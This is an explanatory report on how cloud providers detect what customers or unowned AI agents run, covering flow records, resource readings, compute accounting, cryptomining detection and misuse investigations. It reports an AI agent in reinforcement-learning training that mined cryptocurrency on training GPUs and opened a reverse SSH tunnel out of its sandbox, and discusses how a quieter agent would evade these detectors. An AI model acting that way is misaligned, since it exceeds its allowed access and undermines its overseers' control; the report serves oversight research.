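| Running an agent with no owner | Regular connections to a model company and other services | A company's scheduled AI tasks | No |

In the last case, the direction of connections is only weak evidence on its own. Shoppers open connections to the bookseller's server, while an agent mostly opens its own connections to others and may receive none. Flow records can often show this difference, but a server that makes backups or collects weather data overnight may receive no inbound connections either. Miao and colleagues took a month without inbound traffic as a sign that an address hosted no legitimate service, but that address had also launched more than 144 floods in one day.

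## What do processor, memory and power measurements reveal about the work being done?

Flow records show where a machine's traffic goes but not how hard the machine is working. The provider measures that separately because it has to share each server among several customers and detect hardware failures.

A processor reading may reveal very little about the work being done. Suppose a machine has two processors, which gives it 600 seconds of processor time in each five-minute reading. An AI agent that sends its questions to a model company might take a step every 20 seconds and use 0.4 seconds of processor time on each, to unpack the reply and run a command. That comes to 6 seconds in 600, or 1%. The bookseller's server might also show 1% on a quiet afternoon. Both graphs would be nearly flat, just above zero, and the provider would learn only that neither customer was using much of the machine.

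### Readings from outside the machine

A provider can easily measure a customer machine's processor time, disk activity and network traffic from outside. Memory use is the main exception, because measuring it usually requires software inside the machine.

A hypervisor can roughly estimate memory use without such software. It withdraws access to 100 randomly chosen pages (small blocks) of the machine's memory and counts how many the machine tries to use in the next minute. If the count is 30, roughly 30% of the memory is active. This doesn't require reading the contents, but it measures how much memory is active rather than how much is occupied, so a large database that nobody queries at night would look almost empty.

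GPUs are harder to monitor from outside than ordinary processors. A provider often assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. That machine's operating system controls the GPU, and the usual tools for checking how busy it is run there. Power is easier to measure, because the server's hardware can do it whatever software the customer runs. On a shared server, total power reflects several customers' work, so it is most informative when one customer has the whole server.

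The table draws mainly on a list of observable measurements by Heim and colleagues.

| Measurement | Can the host take it without software in the machine? | What it suggests about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Yes, on a virtual machine | How busy the machine is, and whether it follows a daily rhythm |
| Disk and network volume | Yes | Whether the work mostly stores, sends or calculates |
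| Memory in use | Usually not; a hypervisor can estimate activity | How large the programs and their data are |
| Power draw | Yes | Whether the chips are busy; over time, perhaps training or use of a model |
| GPU core use and memory traffic | Sometimes; difficult on bare metal | Steady in training, usually variable when a model serves users |
| GPU counts of calculations by number format | Sometimes, with the chip maker's tools; difficult on bare metal | AI or scientific computing |
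| Traffic between GPU servers | Yes | Whether several servers share one job |
| Changes to a model's weights in memory | Not at present | Training |

These patterns follow from how the programs work. Training repeats much the same calculation on one batch of data after another, so the chips stay almost uniformly busy. During inference, when a trained model answers questions, the chips get busier as more people ask. AI programs also tend to use low-precision numbers, which have few digits, while weather simulations usually need high-precision ones.

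Cryptocurrency mining, like model training, keeps a chip busy at a constant rate, so a provider that looked only at load could confuse the two. But mining mostly uses whole-number arithmetic, and its chips exchange almost no data with each other, while chips that train one model together exchange data constantly. A provider with several of these measurements can therefore distinguish kinds of work that look identical when only processor load is measured.

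### Predicting a machine from its account's history

Microsoft was already using resource readings to predict customers' behaviour in 2017. *Resource Central*, by Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, describes an Azure system that learns from records of past virtual machines to predict how new ones will behave. Many customers rent more processor capacity than they use, so Azure can use these predictions to pick out machines that will be lightly used and put more of them on one server than the server could run at full load. If the predictions are wrong, the machines slow each other down.

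The system predicts broad classes of behaviour rather than exact numbers. The classes for a machine's lifetime are up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, an hour to a day, and more than a day. For average and near-peak processor use, each class covers a quarter of the scale, so a machine that averages 10% falls in the lowest. The system also predicts how many machines a customer will deploy together.

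Its inputs include the machine's size, operating system and time of order. The most useful input is the share of the account's earlier machines that fell into each class. If an account's last 40 machines each ran for ten minutes, the next one probably will too.

The system also tries to tell whether people are waiting for a machine's answers. It looks for a daily cycle in processor use, since a website is usually busier by day than at night, and labels machines with such a cycle as potentially interactive. The label says "potentially" because a nightly backup has a daily cycle as well. An agent that works at the same pace around the clock would probably be put in the other class, along with scientific calculations and software tests.

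Prediction accuracy ranged from 79% for lifetime to 90% for the interactive class. That is good enough for placing machines on servers, where a wrong guess means some lost speed or unused capacity, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a customer. The classes also describe how much a machine does and for how long, but not why. A small server that an unowned agent had rented for a year would be classed as a long-lived machine with low processor use, and so would the bookseller's.

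The account's history could also help with security. If an account that has only ever run brief tests then keeps 50 large machines at full load for a week, the provider has reason to ask whether somebody has stolen the password. This works best when behaviour changes abruptly. If an agent has run the account from its first day, there is no earlier human activity to compare with.

### Guessing the program from its label

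AWS makes a more specific guess with Compute Optimizer, a tool that recommends cheaper or better-suited machine types to customers. According to AWS (2023), the tool's "inferred workload type" feature uses machine learning to detect the applications that "might be running" on a customer's resources.

According to AWS's *Inferred workload type*, the feature infers what a customer is running from the names of resources, their tags (labels that customers attach to keep track of them) and their configuration. If the bookseller has called a machine "shop-postgres", AWS can guess that it runs PostgreSQL, a common database, without studying its processor use.

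The feature can infer nine applications: Amazon EMR, Apache Cassandra, Apache Hadoop, Memcached, NGINX, PostgreSQL, Redis, Kafka and SQL Server. These programs store, move or process data, or serve websites. AWS uses the guess to estimate how much work it would take to move a workload to its Graviton processors, which may need different versions of the software because they use a different instruction set.

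The feature is on by default for the tool's customers, who can switch it off, and the results appear among their recommendations. These customers want a correct answer, so they have no reason to label their machines misleadingly. The feature provides much weaker evidence about a stranger, because the label is the customer's own claim. AI agents aren't among the nine applications, and even if AWS added them, a machine named "sales-agent" might belong to a company that also employs a whole sales department.

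### Switching off idle machines

Oracle's cloud offers a small allowance of free computing with no end date, but Oracle may take back free machines when resource measurements show that customers have left them idle. *Understanding OCI Always Free Compute* (2026), a blog post, explains that the free machines share limited capacity, and Oracle doesn't want people to reserve it indefinitely without using it.

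In the rules set out in Oracle's *Always Free Resources*, a machine counts as idle if all of these hold over seven days:

- The 95th percentile of processor use is below 20%.
- Network use is below 20%.
- Memory use is below 20%, a test that applies only to the "A1" type, which has Arm-based processors.

The 95th percentile is the level that the readings stay under 95% of the time. The other 5% of a week is 8.4 hours, so a machine could run at full load for a little over an hour every day and still count as idle on the processor test. Using the percentile keeps a short burst of activity, such as an automatic software update, from making an abandoned machine look busy.

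The percentages depend on the size of the machine as well as the work. Work that keeps half a processor busy uses 12.5% of a four-processor machine's capacity and 25% of a two-processor machine's. This matters on Oracle's free tier, where the allowance has dropped from four processors and 24 gigabytes of memory to two processors and 12 gigabytes, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle Quietly Cuts Free Tier Ampere A1 Resources in Half*. A forum thread, *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June*, gives the date of the change.

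Oracle also applies the idle rule to bare-metal machines, which have no hypervisor to measure processor time. The processor readings there, like the memory readings on A1 machines, presumably come from the monitoring agent in Oracle's standard operating-system images. The customer controls the system the agent runs on, so its readings are less dependable than measurements taken from outside that system.

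Oracle's rule on idle machines seems to have changed often. In the forum post *Has anyone noticed that oracle keeps changing the idle requirements*, newcool1230 reports that the processor threshold rose from 10% in March to 15% in May and then to 20%. In *OCI has reclaimed idle (NOT!) Always Free compute resources*, a post on Oracle's own forum, a customer complained that Oracle had stopped machines while the customer was working on them, although their processor use exceeded the 10% threshold then in force. Nobody has confirmed the complaint, and one post isn't enough to tell how common such mistakes are.

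An agent that mostly waits for a model company's replies could easily meet Oracle's definition of idle. Oracle would then stop it without suspecting anything, just as it would stop a student's forgotten project. But the rule covers only free machines. A paying customer's idle machine earns the provider as much as a busy one and puts less strain on the server, so the provider has no similar motive to switch it off.

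### Classifying AI work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of work a machine is doing from measurements taken outside it. Heim and colleagues asked whether providers could use it to tell a government which customers were training frontier models, the largest and most advanced AI systems. They sorted the available data into five types and assessed what each could contribute.

| Type of data | Did providers collect it in 2024? | What it could help verify | How far could a customer falsify it? |
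|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Yes | Identity | Much of it |
| Billing records of hardware and hours | Yes | Kind and amount of work | Hardly or not at all |
| Readings from the cluster, such as power and traffic between servers | Yes | Kind and amount of work | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Readings from single servers, such as chip use | Some did | Kind and amount of work | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
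| The workload's own code and data | No | All of these, and details such as the training data | Not assessed as a whole |

Billing records are the hardest data to falsify and the easiest to use. A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is far more likely to be training a large model than one who orders eight, so providers can roughly classify customers from their orders alone. Heim and colleagues suggest using this classification to pick out the few large customers for closer examination.

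For those customers, measurements could then separate training from other stages of a model's life. The paper distinguishes the design stage, when researchers try out ideas, from the main training run, from later refinement on smaller sets of data, and from deployment. It expected a frontier training run in 2024 to have four visible features:

- tens of thousands of AI chips working together
- a fairly constant rate of calculation
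- regular patterns of data exchange within and between servers
- little traffic to and from the internet while the run lasts

The paper's interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, indicated that they often already collect such measurements to understand customers' work and improve their services. The sample is small, but published research from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba also describes collecting such data for business purposes.

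Heim and colleagues set out how a provider might build a working system:

1. It lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. Most providers specialise, so the list could be short.
2. It runs or simulates known kinds of work on that hardware and records the measurements with the correct label attached.
3. It sets thresholds by hand, or trains a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories), and tests the result on the labelled data.
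4. When a customer asks for that hardware, the provider checks who the customer is and asks what the work will be.
5. It compares the answer with the measurements and investigates further where they disagree or where the classifier is unsure.

Classifying a workload is much easier if the provider asks the customer what it is for, because the classifier only has to check whether the readings fit that purpose, rather than work out what the machine is doing from scratch.

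### What the 95% figure measures

The best-known evidence that workload classification works is an accuracy of 95% on data from TX-Gaia, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the data, which consist of measurements over time of processor, GPU and memory use, GPU temperature, and file reads and writes, plus a log of which job ran where. The researchers ran common neural networks for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items) and labelled the jobs by hand, producing a set of 3,430 labelled jobs covering ten kinds of neural network.

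Jobs run for different lengths of time, but most classifiers need inputs of one fixed size. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) compared three ways of handling this. The first takes a fixed number of readings from each record, and the second replaces the record with summary statistics such as averages. The third converts the record into frequencies, the speeds at which the readings rise and fall, and keeps a selection of them. The best models classified more than 95% of the examples correctly, an improvement of 5% on earlier methods.

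That accuracy is impressive for identifying which of ten known networks a job was training, since random guessing among ten equally common networks would be right 10% of the time. But every labelled job was AI training, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier separates AI from video rendering or training from a chat service, let alone whether it can tell if a job has an owner.

The classifier also had some readings that a cloud provider renting out plain virtual machines would lack. A university that runs its own cluster runs the operating systems on it too, so it can read memory use and GPU activity from inside them.

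The classifier's accuracy could also be too high if records from the same job appeared in both the training and test data. The experiments used more than 17,000 GPU records from the 3,430 jobs, about five per job, because one job often used several GPUs. Records from the same job resemble each other closely, so the classifier could then score well by recognising the job instead of the kind of network.

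Heim and colleagues give their own reasons for caution. Researchers who run the labelled jobs themselves probably use more uniform software and data than real customers do. The studies also covered few types and sizes of hardware. A 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent company to a regulator. A classifier would also need updating, since the patterns change as engineers find better ways to train models. Customers could make classification harder by disguising their work, though the paper expects most forms of disguise to waste a good deal of computing.

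Some studies of high-performance computing, the large scientific calculations that universities and laboratories run, have reached similar accuracy using power readings alone. This is encouraging for classifying workloads from outside, because power is one of the few measurements that need nothing from the customer's software. The same doubts about laboratory conditions apply.

*Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), which describes research competitions for the US Department of the Air Force, lists identifying policy violations as one aim of analysing data-centre logs, along with saving energy and improving scheduling. Its classification challenge, however, concerns the kind of computation, and deciding whether a computation breaks a rule also requires knowing what the customer was allowed to run. If a university cluster forbids cryptocurrency mining, for example, a classifier that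 recognises mining would be enough. A public cloud allows most kinds of work to anyone who pays, so the kind of computation alone would less often show a violation.

There is still no general solution for classifying workloads or verifying claims about them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both as open technical problems.

### How much computation was possible?

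A provider can skip the question of what a customer did and ask how much the customer could have done. This is compute accounting, and in its simplest form it needs only the bill. The provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate and by the time the customer had them:

largest possible computation = chips × peak operations per second × seconds

If an account rents eight chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each chip can do 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation, the chips could do up to 8 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 operations in total, or about 2 × 10^22.

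A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The eight chips fall short of that by a factor of about 5,000 and would need roughly 400 years at full speed to reach it. The provider can therefore rule out a reportable training run on that account without measuring anything on the machine, even if its memory is encrypted.

The true amount of computation is always lower than this limit because chips wait for data and for each other. Heim and colleagues assume 34% of peak speed in an example where about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 34% of peak speed, the eight chips would perform about 7 × 10^21 operations.

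A chip's peak rate also depends on precision, since it works faster with low-precision numbers. The paper's example implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100. At the round 10^15 used above, the same cluster would reach 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A regulator setting a threshold would therefore have to specify which kind of operation counts.

A provider that wants to know how much work a chip is actually doing has to measure it, which Heim and colleagues call the empirical approach. The most direct source is the counters inside an AI chip that record how many instructions it has executed, but reading them may require the chip maker's software and access to the server. The flow of data to and from the chip's memory gives a less direct estimate. As a fallback, the provider can measure power. A busy chip uses far more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion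 to work, so a chip at 60% of its maximum power is not necessarily doing 60% of its maximum work. The provider has to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

Even an exact count of operations doesn't show how they were divided among jobs. The same 2 × 10^22 operations could come from one training run, from 20 small ones, or from a model that answered questions all month. The total is still an upper limit on the size of any one job, so it is useful even when classification fails.

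The limit is much less useful for finding an agent that runs its own model. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to produce one token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11. At peak speed, eight chips could produce about 100 billion tokens in a month. The real figure would be far lower, mainly because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. But even a thousandth of the peak figure would be 100 million tokens, enough for an agent to work for weeks. Such an account would fall below a reporting threshold for frontier training by a factor of thousands. An agent that buys its answers from a model company would be even further below it, since its own server does hardly any of the calculation.

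## How well have providers caught unauthorized cryptocurrency mining?

Load measurements combined with network records can often show that a machine is mining cryptocurrency, though load measurements can't show whether it has an owner. Thieves like mining because it turns stolen computing time into money without the need to find a buyer. It is also one of the easiest workloads to recognise without looking inside the machine.

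### Why mining stands out

A mining program takes a batch of recent transactions, adds a number, and runs the result through a fixed calculation called a hash function. If the output falls below a target, the miner earns new coins. The output almost never does, so the program changes the number and tries again, as fast as the chip allows.

An idle miner earns nothing, so its processor or GPU usually runs close to 100% day and night.

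One machine might search for years without success. Most miners therefore join a pool, which divides the search among many machines and shares out the rewards. Each machine regularly contacts the pool's servers to fetch work and submit results, usually through one of a few standard protocols. Pools publish their addresses to attract miners, so security teams can add them to a watch list.

Everyone who mines a given currency has to use the same calculation, including its fixed constants. A scanner that can read a machine's memory can search for those constants, even in an unfamiliar program.

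A victim's complaint about the bill also limits how long the theft can last and gives the provider a confirmed case to test its detectors on.

Mining on rented machines also normally loses money, as the Parks fraud showed. Someone who mines in a cloud is therefore probably not planning to pay, which makes mining much better evidence of theft than a new email domain. According to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, running mining software on its cloud breaks its terms of service, so Google has grounds to act whether a thief or the customer started the mining.

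### How Google, AWS and Microsoft look for it

Google sells mining detection with the Premium and Enterprise tiers of Security Command Center. Besides the memory scanner, which searches from the hypervisor, there is a service called Event Threat Detection that searches logs. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* divides the alerts into two stages. Stage 0 alerts are for events that often come before mining:

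- The key to a service account (an account that a program uses) has turned up on GitHub.
- Somebody has changed a Google Cloud service through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses.
- A long-unused service account has suddenly become active.

Stage 1 alerts mean a miner is running. The scanner has found a mining constant or the fingerprint of a known mining program in memory, or the logs show that a machine has contacted or looked up a known mining address or domain. The domain alert works only if the customer has turned on logging of domain lookups.

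In its announcement of the protection program, Google Cloud claimed that only a product built into the cloud's infrastructure could offer all of this. That is true of memory scanning from the hypervisor, but matching traffic against a list of mining pools is much easier, and any company that can see the traffic can do it.

AWS's equivalent is GuardDuty, a threat-detection service that customers switch on. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. An intruder used stolen credentials with broad permissions to sign in to customers' accounts from an outside hosting company. The intruder checked how many machines each account could start and tested its permissions with trial requests that didn't start any. Miners were running within 10 minutes of the break-in.

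The intruder's orders included 14 groups of virtual machines, each set to start at 20 machines and grow to as many as 999 if the account's quotas allowed. The intruder then turned on a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a machine until they turn the setting off, which slows the clean-up.

GuardDuty caught this by matching connections to known mining pools and flagging that the credentials were being used from an unusual network and for unusual requests. If the customer had also enabled Runtime Monitoring, which collects signals from inside the machine, GuardDuty could detect the mining program itself. AWS's engineers recognised the campaign when they saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts, a comparison no single victim could have made. AWS calls the detection "highly effective", but this is hard to check because it does not say how many accounts the intruder got into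 or how long the miners ran.

Microsoft's Defender for Cloud also has a mining alert, based on domain lookups.

The table shows who takes each measurement and who reads the result.

| Signal | Who takes the measurement | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a known mining pool | The provider | The customer, if the service is on; the provider can also search its own flow records |
| Mining constants or a known miner in memory | Google's hypervisor | The customer, on a paid tier |
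| A mining program among the running processes | Software inside the machine | The customer |
| Odd behaviour by an account | The provider, from its log of requests | The customer, if the service is on; AWS's engineers also compare accounts |
| Steady full load | The provider | Both, though it proves little alone |
| A sudden jump in charges | The provider | Both |

Most of the specific signals go to the customer, even when the customer is the one mining.

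### How common it is, how fast and how costly

Google has published several figures on how common unauthorized mining is, and they measure different things. Its first Threat Horizons report, in 2021, found that intruders used most of the compromised machines for mining. Attackers took as little as 30 minutes to break into an exposed machine, and eight hours in most cases, according to ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*. Google concluded that the attackers were scanning its whole range of addresses rather than choosing victims. Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection* later reported that mining occurred in 65% of cases involving compromised cloud accounts.

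Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, gives a very different picture. Attackers targeted data in 73% of the cloud incidents that Google's response teams handled, on any company's cloud. The report has no separate category for mining. The closest category, "resources co-opting", accounted for 5% of incidents and includes cases such as taking over a company's file-sharing service to host phishing pages.

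Mining may still be common. The 65% figure describes compromised accounts, while the newer figure describes incidents serious enough for a company to call in specialists. A company that finds a miner probably deletes it and changes its passwords without hiring anyone, so the newer sample would miss most mining.

Both the newer report and AWS's account show that miners arrive quickly. In late 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Within about 48 hours, Google saw attackers using the flaw to install miners, so weekly security updates would have been too slow to reliably prevent these attacks.

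The cost depends on how many machines the thief can start and how long they run. If each of the 14 groups in the AWS campaign reached its initial 20 machines, the thief had 280. At an assumed $1 an hour each, they would cost $6,720 a day, or about $47,000 if nobody looked at the account for a week. Machines with powerful GPUs cost far more.

### Google's offer to pay for its misses

Google's Cryptomining Protection Program is unusual because it compensates customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier for mining attacks that Google doesn't detect and report. They can claim credits for the computing charges, up to $1 million in any 12 months.

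The conditions are strict:

- The customer must turn on both detection services for the whole organisation, log domain lookups, and keep the required access permissions in place.
- The customer must give Google a security contact and watch that inbox continuously. Google explains that attackers often start at night, on weekends and on holidays.
- The program covers only Linux machines on Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service. It excludes Windows, confidential machines, Kubernetes (a system for running software in containers) and serverless functions.
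- It excludes mining that the customer started.
- The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack and provide evidence of it.

A customer who relies on the monthly bill can miss the 30-day deadline. If an attack begins on October 1, the deadline is October 31, before the customer has seen October's total.

Any Stage 0 or Stage 1 alert from Google counts as notice, after which the customer must deal with the attack and pay for whatever happens. A warning that a dormant service account has become active would therefore end Google's liability, even if nobody at the customer's company understood that mining might follow. If the alert comes late, the customer can claim only for the time before it arrived.

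The program suggests that Google expects to catch most mining on the machines it covers, but the terms don't give a detection rate, and they exclude machines that Google's scanner can't read. A customer with a successful claim has to help Google's engineers collect evidence, such as the mining software and logs of the intruder's actions, so Google gets details of the attacks it missed.

### Hetzner and the Solana validators

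A host can also recognise a lawful workload that its customer runs openly. In November 2022 Hetzner, a large German hosting company, blocked servers that its customers were using as validators for Solana, a blockchain. Solana's validators lock up coins as a stake and vote on which transactions are valid, instead of mining. Hetzner's terms banned mining, and the company had said a few months earlier that the ban also covered staking-based systems. Validators holding roughly a fifth of Solana's stake went offline, though the network kept running.

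Hetzner wouldn't have needed to look inside anyone's server. Validators exchange heavy traffic with each other all day, and the network makes its nodes' internet addresses public so that they can find one another. Any host can compare that list with the addresses it has rented out. (Hetzner does not seem to have explained its method, so this is only the simplest possibility.)

These customers paid their bills and hadn't broken into anything. Hetzner could act without a victim's complaint because it had a rule against the workload and a way to recognise it. A provider needs both to do this.

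### An AI agent that mined during training

The best-known case of mining by an AI agent happened while Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) were building ROME, a language model that writes code and carries out other long tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow*, their paper on ROME, covers the incident in only a few paragraphs on safety. The paper appeared on December 31, 2025, and drew wide attention only some months later.

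Part of the work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team ran the sandboxes with its own system, ROCK, which is supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

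The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in. This was sensible, since criminals frequently install miners on other people's servers and often explore the surrounding network. The team couldn't have told from the firewall's alerts who was responsible, because a mining program sends much the same traffic whoever starts it.

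But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team found that the agent itself had taken the steps that produced the traffic, although they were neither requested nor needed for any task.

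Wang and colleagues report that the agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is the standard tool for remote login. Firewalls mostly guard against unwanted incoming connections, but in a reverse tunnel the server connects outward, and the computer at the other end can then use that connection to reach back in.

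In response, the team added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, along with tasks with deliberate temptations, such as a coding job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened restrictions on the model.

#### Whose firewall was it?

The product was probably Cloud Firewall, which Alibaba Cloud develops and runs as a service, though Wang and colleagues don't name it. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for defending against mining programs*, Cloud Firewall detects the addresses of known mining pools, common mining protocols and downloads of known mining malware, which fits the alerts the team received. *What is Cloud Firewall* says that customers activate the service, choose the policies and review the alerts themselves. The free edition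 doesn't detect mining.

If this identification is right, Alibaba Cloud built the detector, and the team received the alarm as a customer. Axios describes the researchers as affiliated with Alibaba, however, so the line between provider and customer may have been less clear than usual. A team that had not bought the service would have had to rely on Alibaba Cloud's own monitoring, or on somebody noticing that training had slowed down.

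The firewall showed that a server was doing something forbidden, but only the team's training logs showed that an AI agent was responsible. GPU load would probably have been a poor clue, because people expect the GPUs in a training cluster to be busy.

#### What remains uncertain

*Let It Flow* doesn't report how many GPUs the agent used for mining, for how long, or whether it earned anything. It also doesn't identify the computer at the other end of the tunnel.

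It is not entirely clear which model was responsible. Most readers have taken the agent to be ROME in training, which is the more natural reading, since Wang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning. But they describe the incident in the part of the paper about collecting training data, and they collected some of that data by letting other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, work in sandboxes.

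The agent's reason for mining is even less certain. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of the training, which might mean the agent wanted money or computing power as a step towards some goal. It could equally mean the training rewarded a sequence of actions that happened to include mining. The paper gives no evidence to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's requests for comment, and all the published evidence comes from the researchers themselves. Still, the match between alerts and logs makes it fairly believable that an agent did the mining.

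### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves can now profit faster from someone else's cloud account by using it to run AI models and selling the access, instead of mining cryptocurrency. The security industry calls this LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports 2026 findings from Google's researchers that some attacks ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Some bills reached $1 million before the victims cut off the attackers.

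One thief made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The 280 mining machines in the earlier example would take about five months to run up the same bill. The thief was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sells unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers think the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

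A thief's requests to an AI model go to the same service that honest customers use, so there is no equivalent of a mining pool to put on a watch list. Generating text or code is also the service's intended use. The remaining evidence is mostly how much the model is used and by whom, which the provider records well because it charges by the token. In several incidents, intruders switched on AI services that had been off in the victim's account. The request to do so goes through the control plane, and it is a strong warning sign at a company that has never used AI models. A sudden rise in use is weaker evidence at a company that already uses them heavily.

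These thefts still leave a victim with a very large bill, so few should stay hidden for long. Google's researchers expect criminals to come to prefer them to mining. If the researchers are right, the detectors that providers have tested most thoroughly will cover a shrinking share of thefts.

Thieves also combine mining with the use of hijacked AI models. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. Attackers sent it the complete instructions for an agent, which Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The miners would trigger the usual alarms on the victims' machines. The provider hosting the agent's server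 would have fewer signs to detect, mainly the agent's scanning and its requests to other people's models.

### What carries over to quiet use

Mining is easy to find because it runs at a steady full load, connects to a pool, repeats a fixed calculation and leaves a victim with a bill. An agent that works quietly on a paid server has almost none of these features. ROME's developers found a misbehaving agent without looking for one, because it mined cryptocurrency and probed the network, and the firewall's makers had prepared for criminals who do the same. If the agent had used the GPU time for something that needed no suspicious connection, the firewall would have had little to detect.

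Comparing accounts, as AWS's engineers did, might still reveal many copies of one agent that all order the same machines in the same way, but a single agent would not produce such a pattern.

Google could in principle add the fingerprints of popular agent programs to its memory scanner, but it bans mining and has no similar rule to enforce against customers who run agents.

For important servers, Alibaba Cloud recommends the most general defence, which is to list the few outside addresses the server usually connects to and block everything else. This would stop an agent from contacting any unlisted address, whatever its purpose. Because the customer writes the list, it protects an owner against an agent on the owner's own machines, but it would not constrain an agent that is itself the customer.

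Alibaba Cloud also tells customers that they have removed the miner if seven days pass without a mining alert. This is a reasonable test, because a miner that goes a week without contacting a pool usually isn't earning anything. A week without alerts would be almost no evidence of whether an unowned agent was running on the same machine.

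## Who noticed first when a customer or an AI agent misused a cloud service?

Mining detectors work because their makers know what to look for, but nobody had a ready-made detector for two more recent cases of misuse. In 2025, Microsoft investigated whether a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using Azure for mass surveillance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, from a sandbox on the cloud platform Modal. Investigators later found plenty of records in both cases, but someone other than the cloud provider gave the first warning.

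### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, along with internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

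The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine equates this to roughly 200 million hours of audio. That figure is converted from storage volume at about 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for music files, and the same volume could hold video or backups. The magazine also says nobody can tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

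The project began in late 2021, when the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. By early 2022, engineers from both sides were designing a separate area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services.

### The finding of May 2025

Microsoft had already investigated a similar accusation. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, according to an AP story that Fortune carried in May 2025. After these media reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

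After the review, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The statement doesn't mention checking how much storage the ministry used or where.

Microsoft said it could not see software that customers run on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies provide. If the Guardian was right, neither gap explains why the review missed the recordings, because they were on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres.

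A finding of "no evidence" is more reassuring when the search was more likely to detect misuse. If interviews and documents would expose this kind of misuse one time in five, finding nothing would reduce the odds that it occurred by only a fifth.

### Checking the accusation without opening files

Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's content.

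On September 25, 2025, 50 days after the article, Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of them complied with the terms.

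The evidence about storage would have existed before August, but it is much easier to confirm a specific accusation from records than to suspect misuse from them in the first place. The Guardian named a customer, a country, a type of file and an approximate volume. An investigator could look up the customer and check whether the country and volume matched. Without the article, an analyst would have seen a large government customer storing more data and buying AI services, as many lawful customers do.

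Growth in the account would also have looked like good business. Storing 11,500 terabytes costs about $230,000 a month, at an assumed price of two cents a gigabyte a month. In documents from 2023, as +972 Magazine describes them, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to store about ten times as much data. A fraud team might investigate a tenfold increase in a customer's bill, but the sales team expected growth on that scale from this account.

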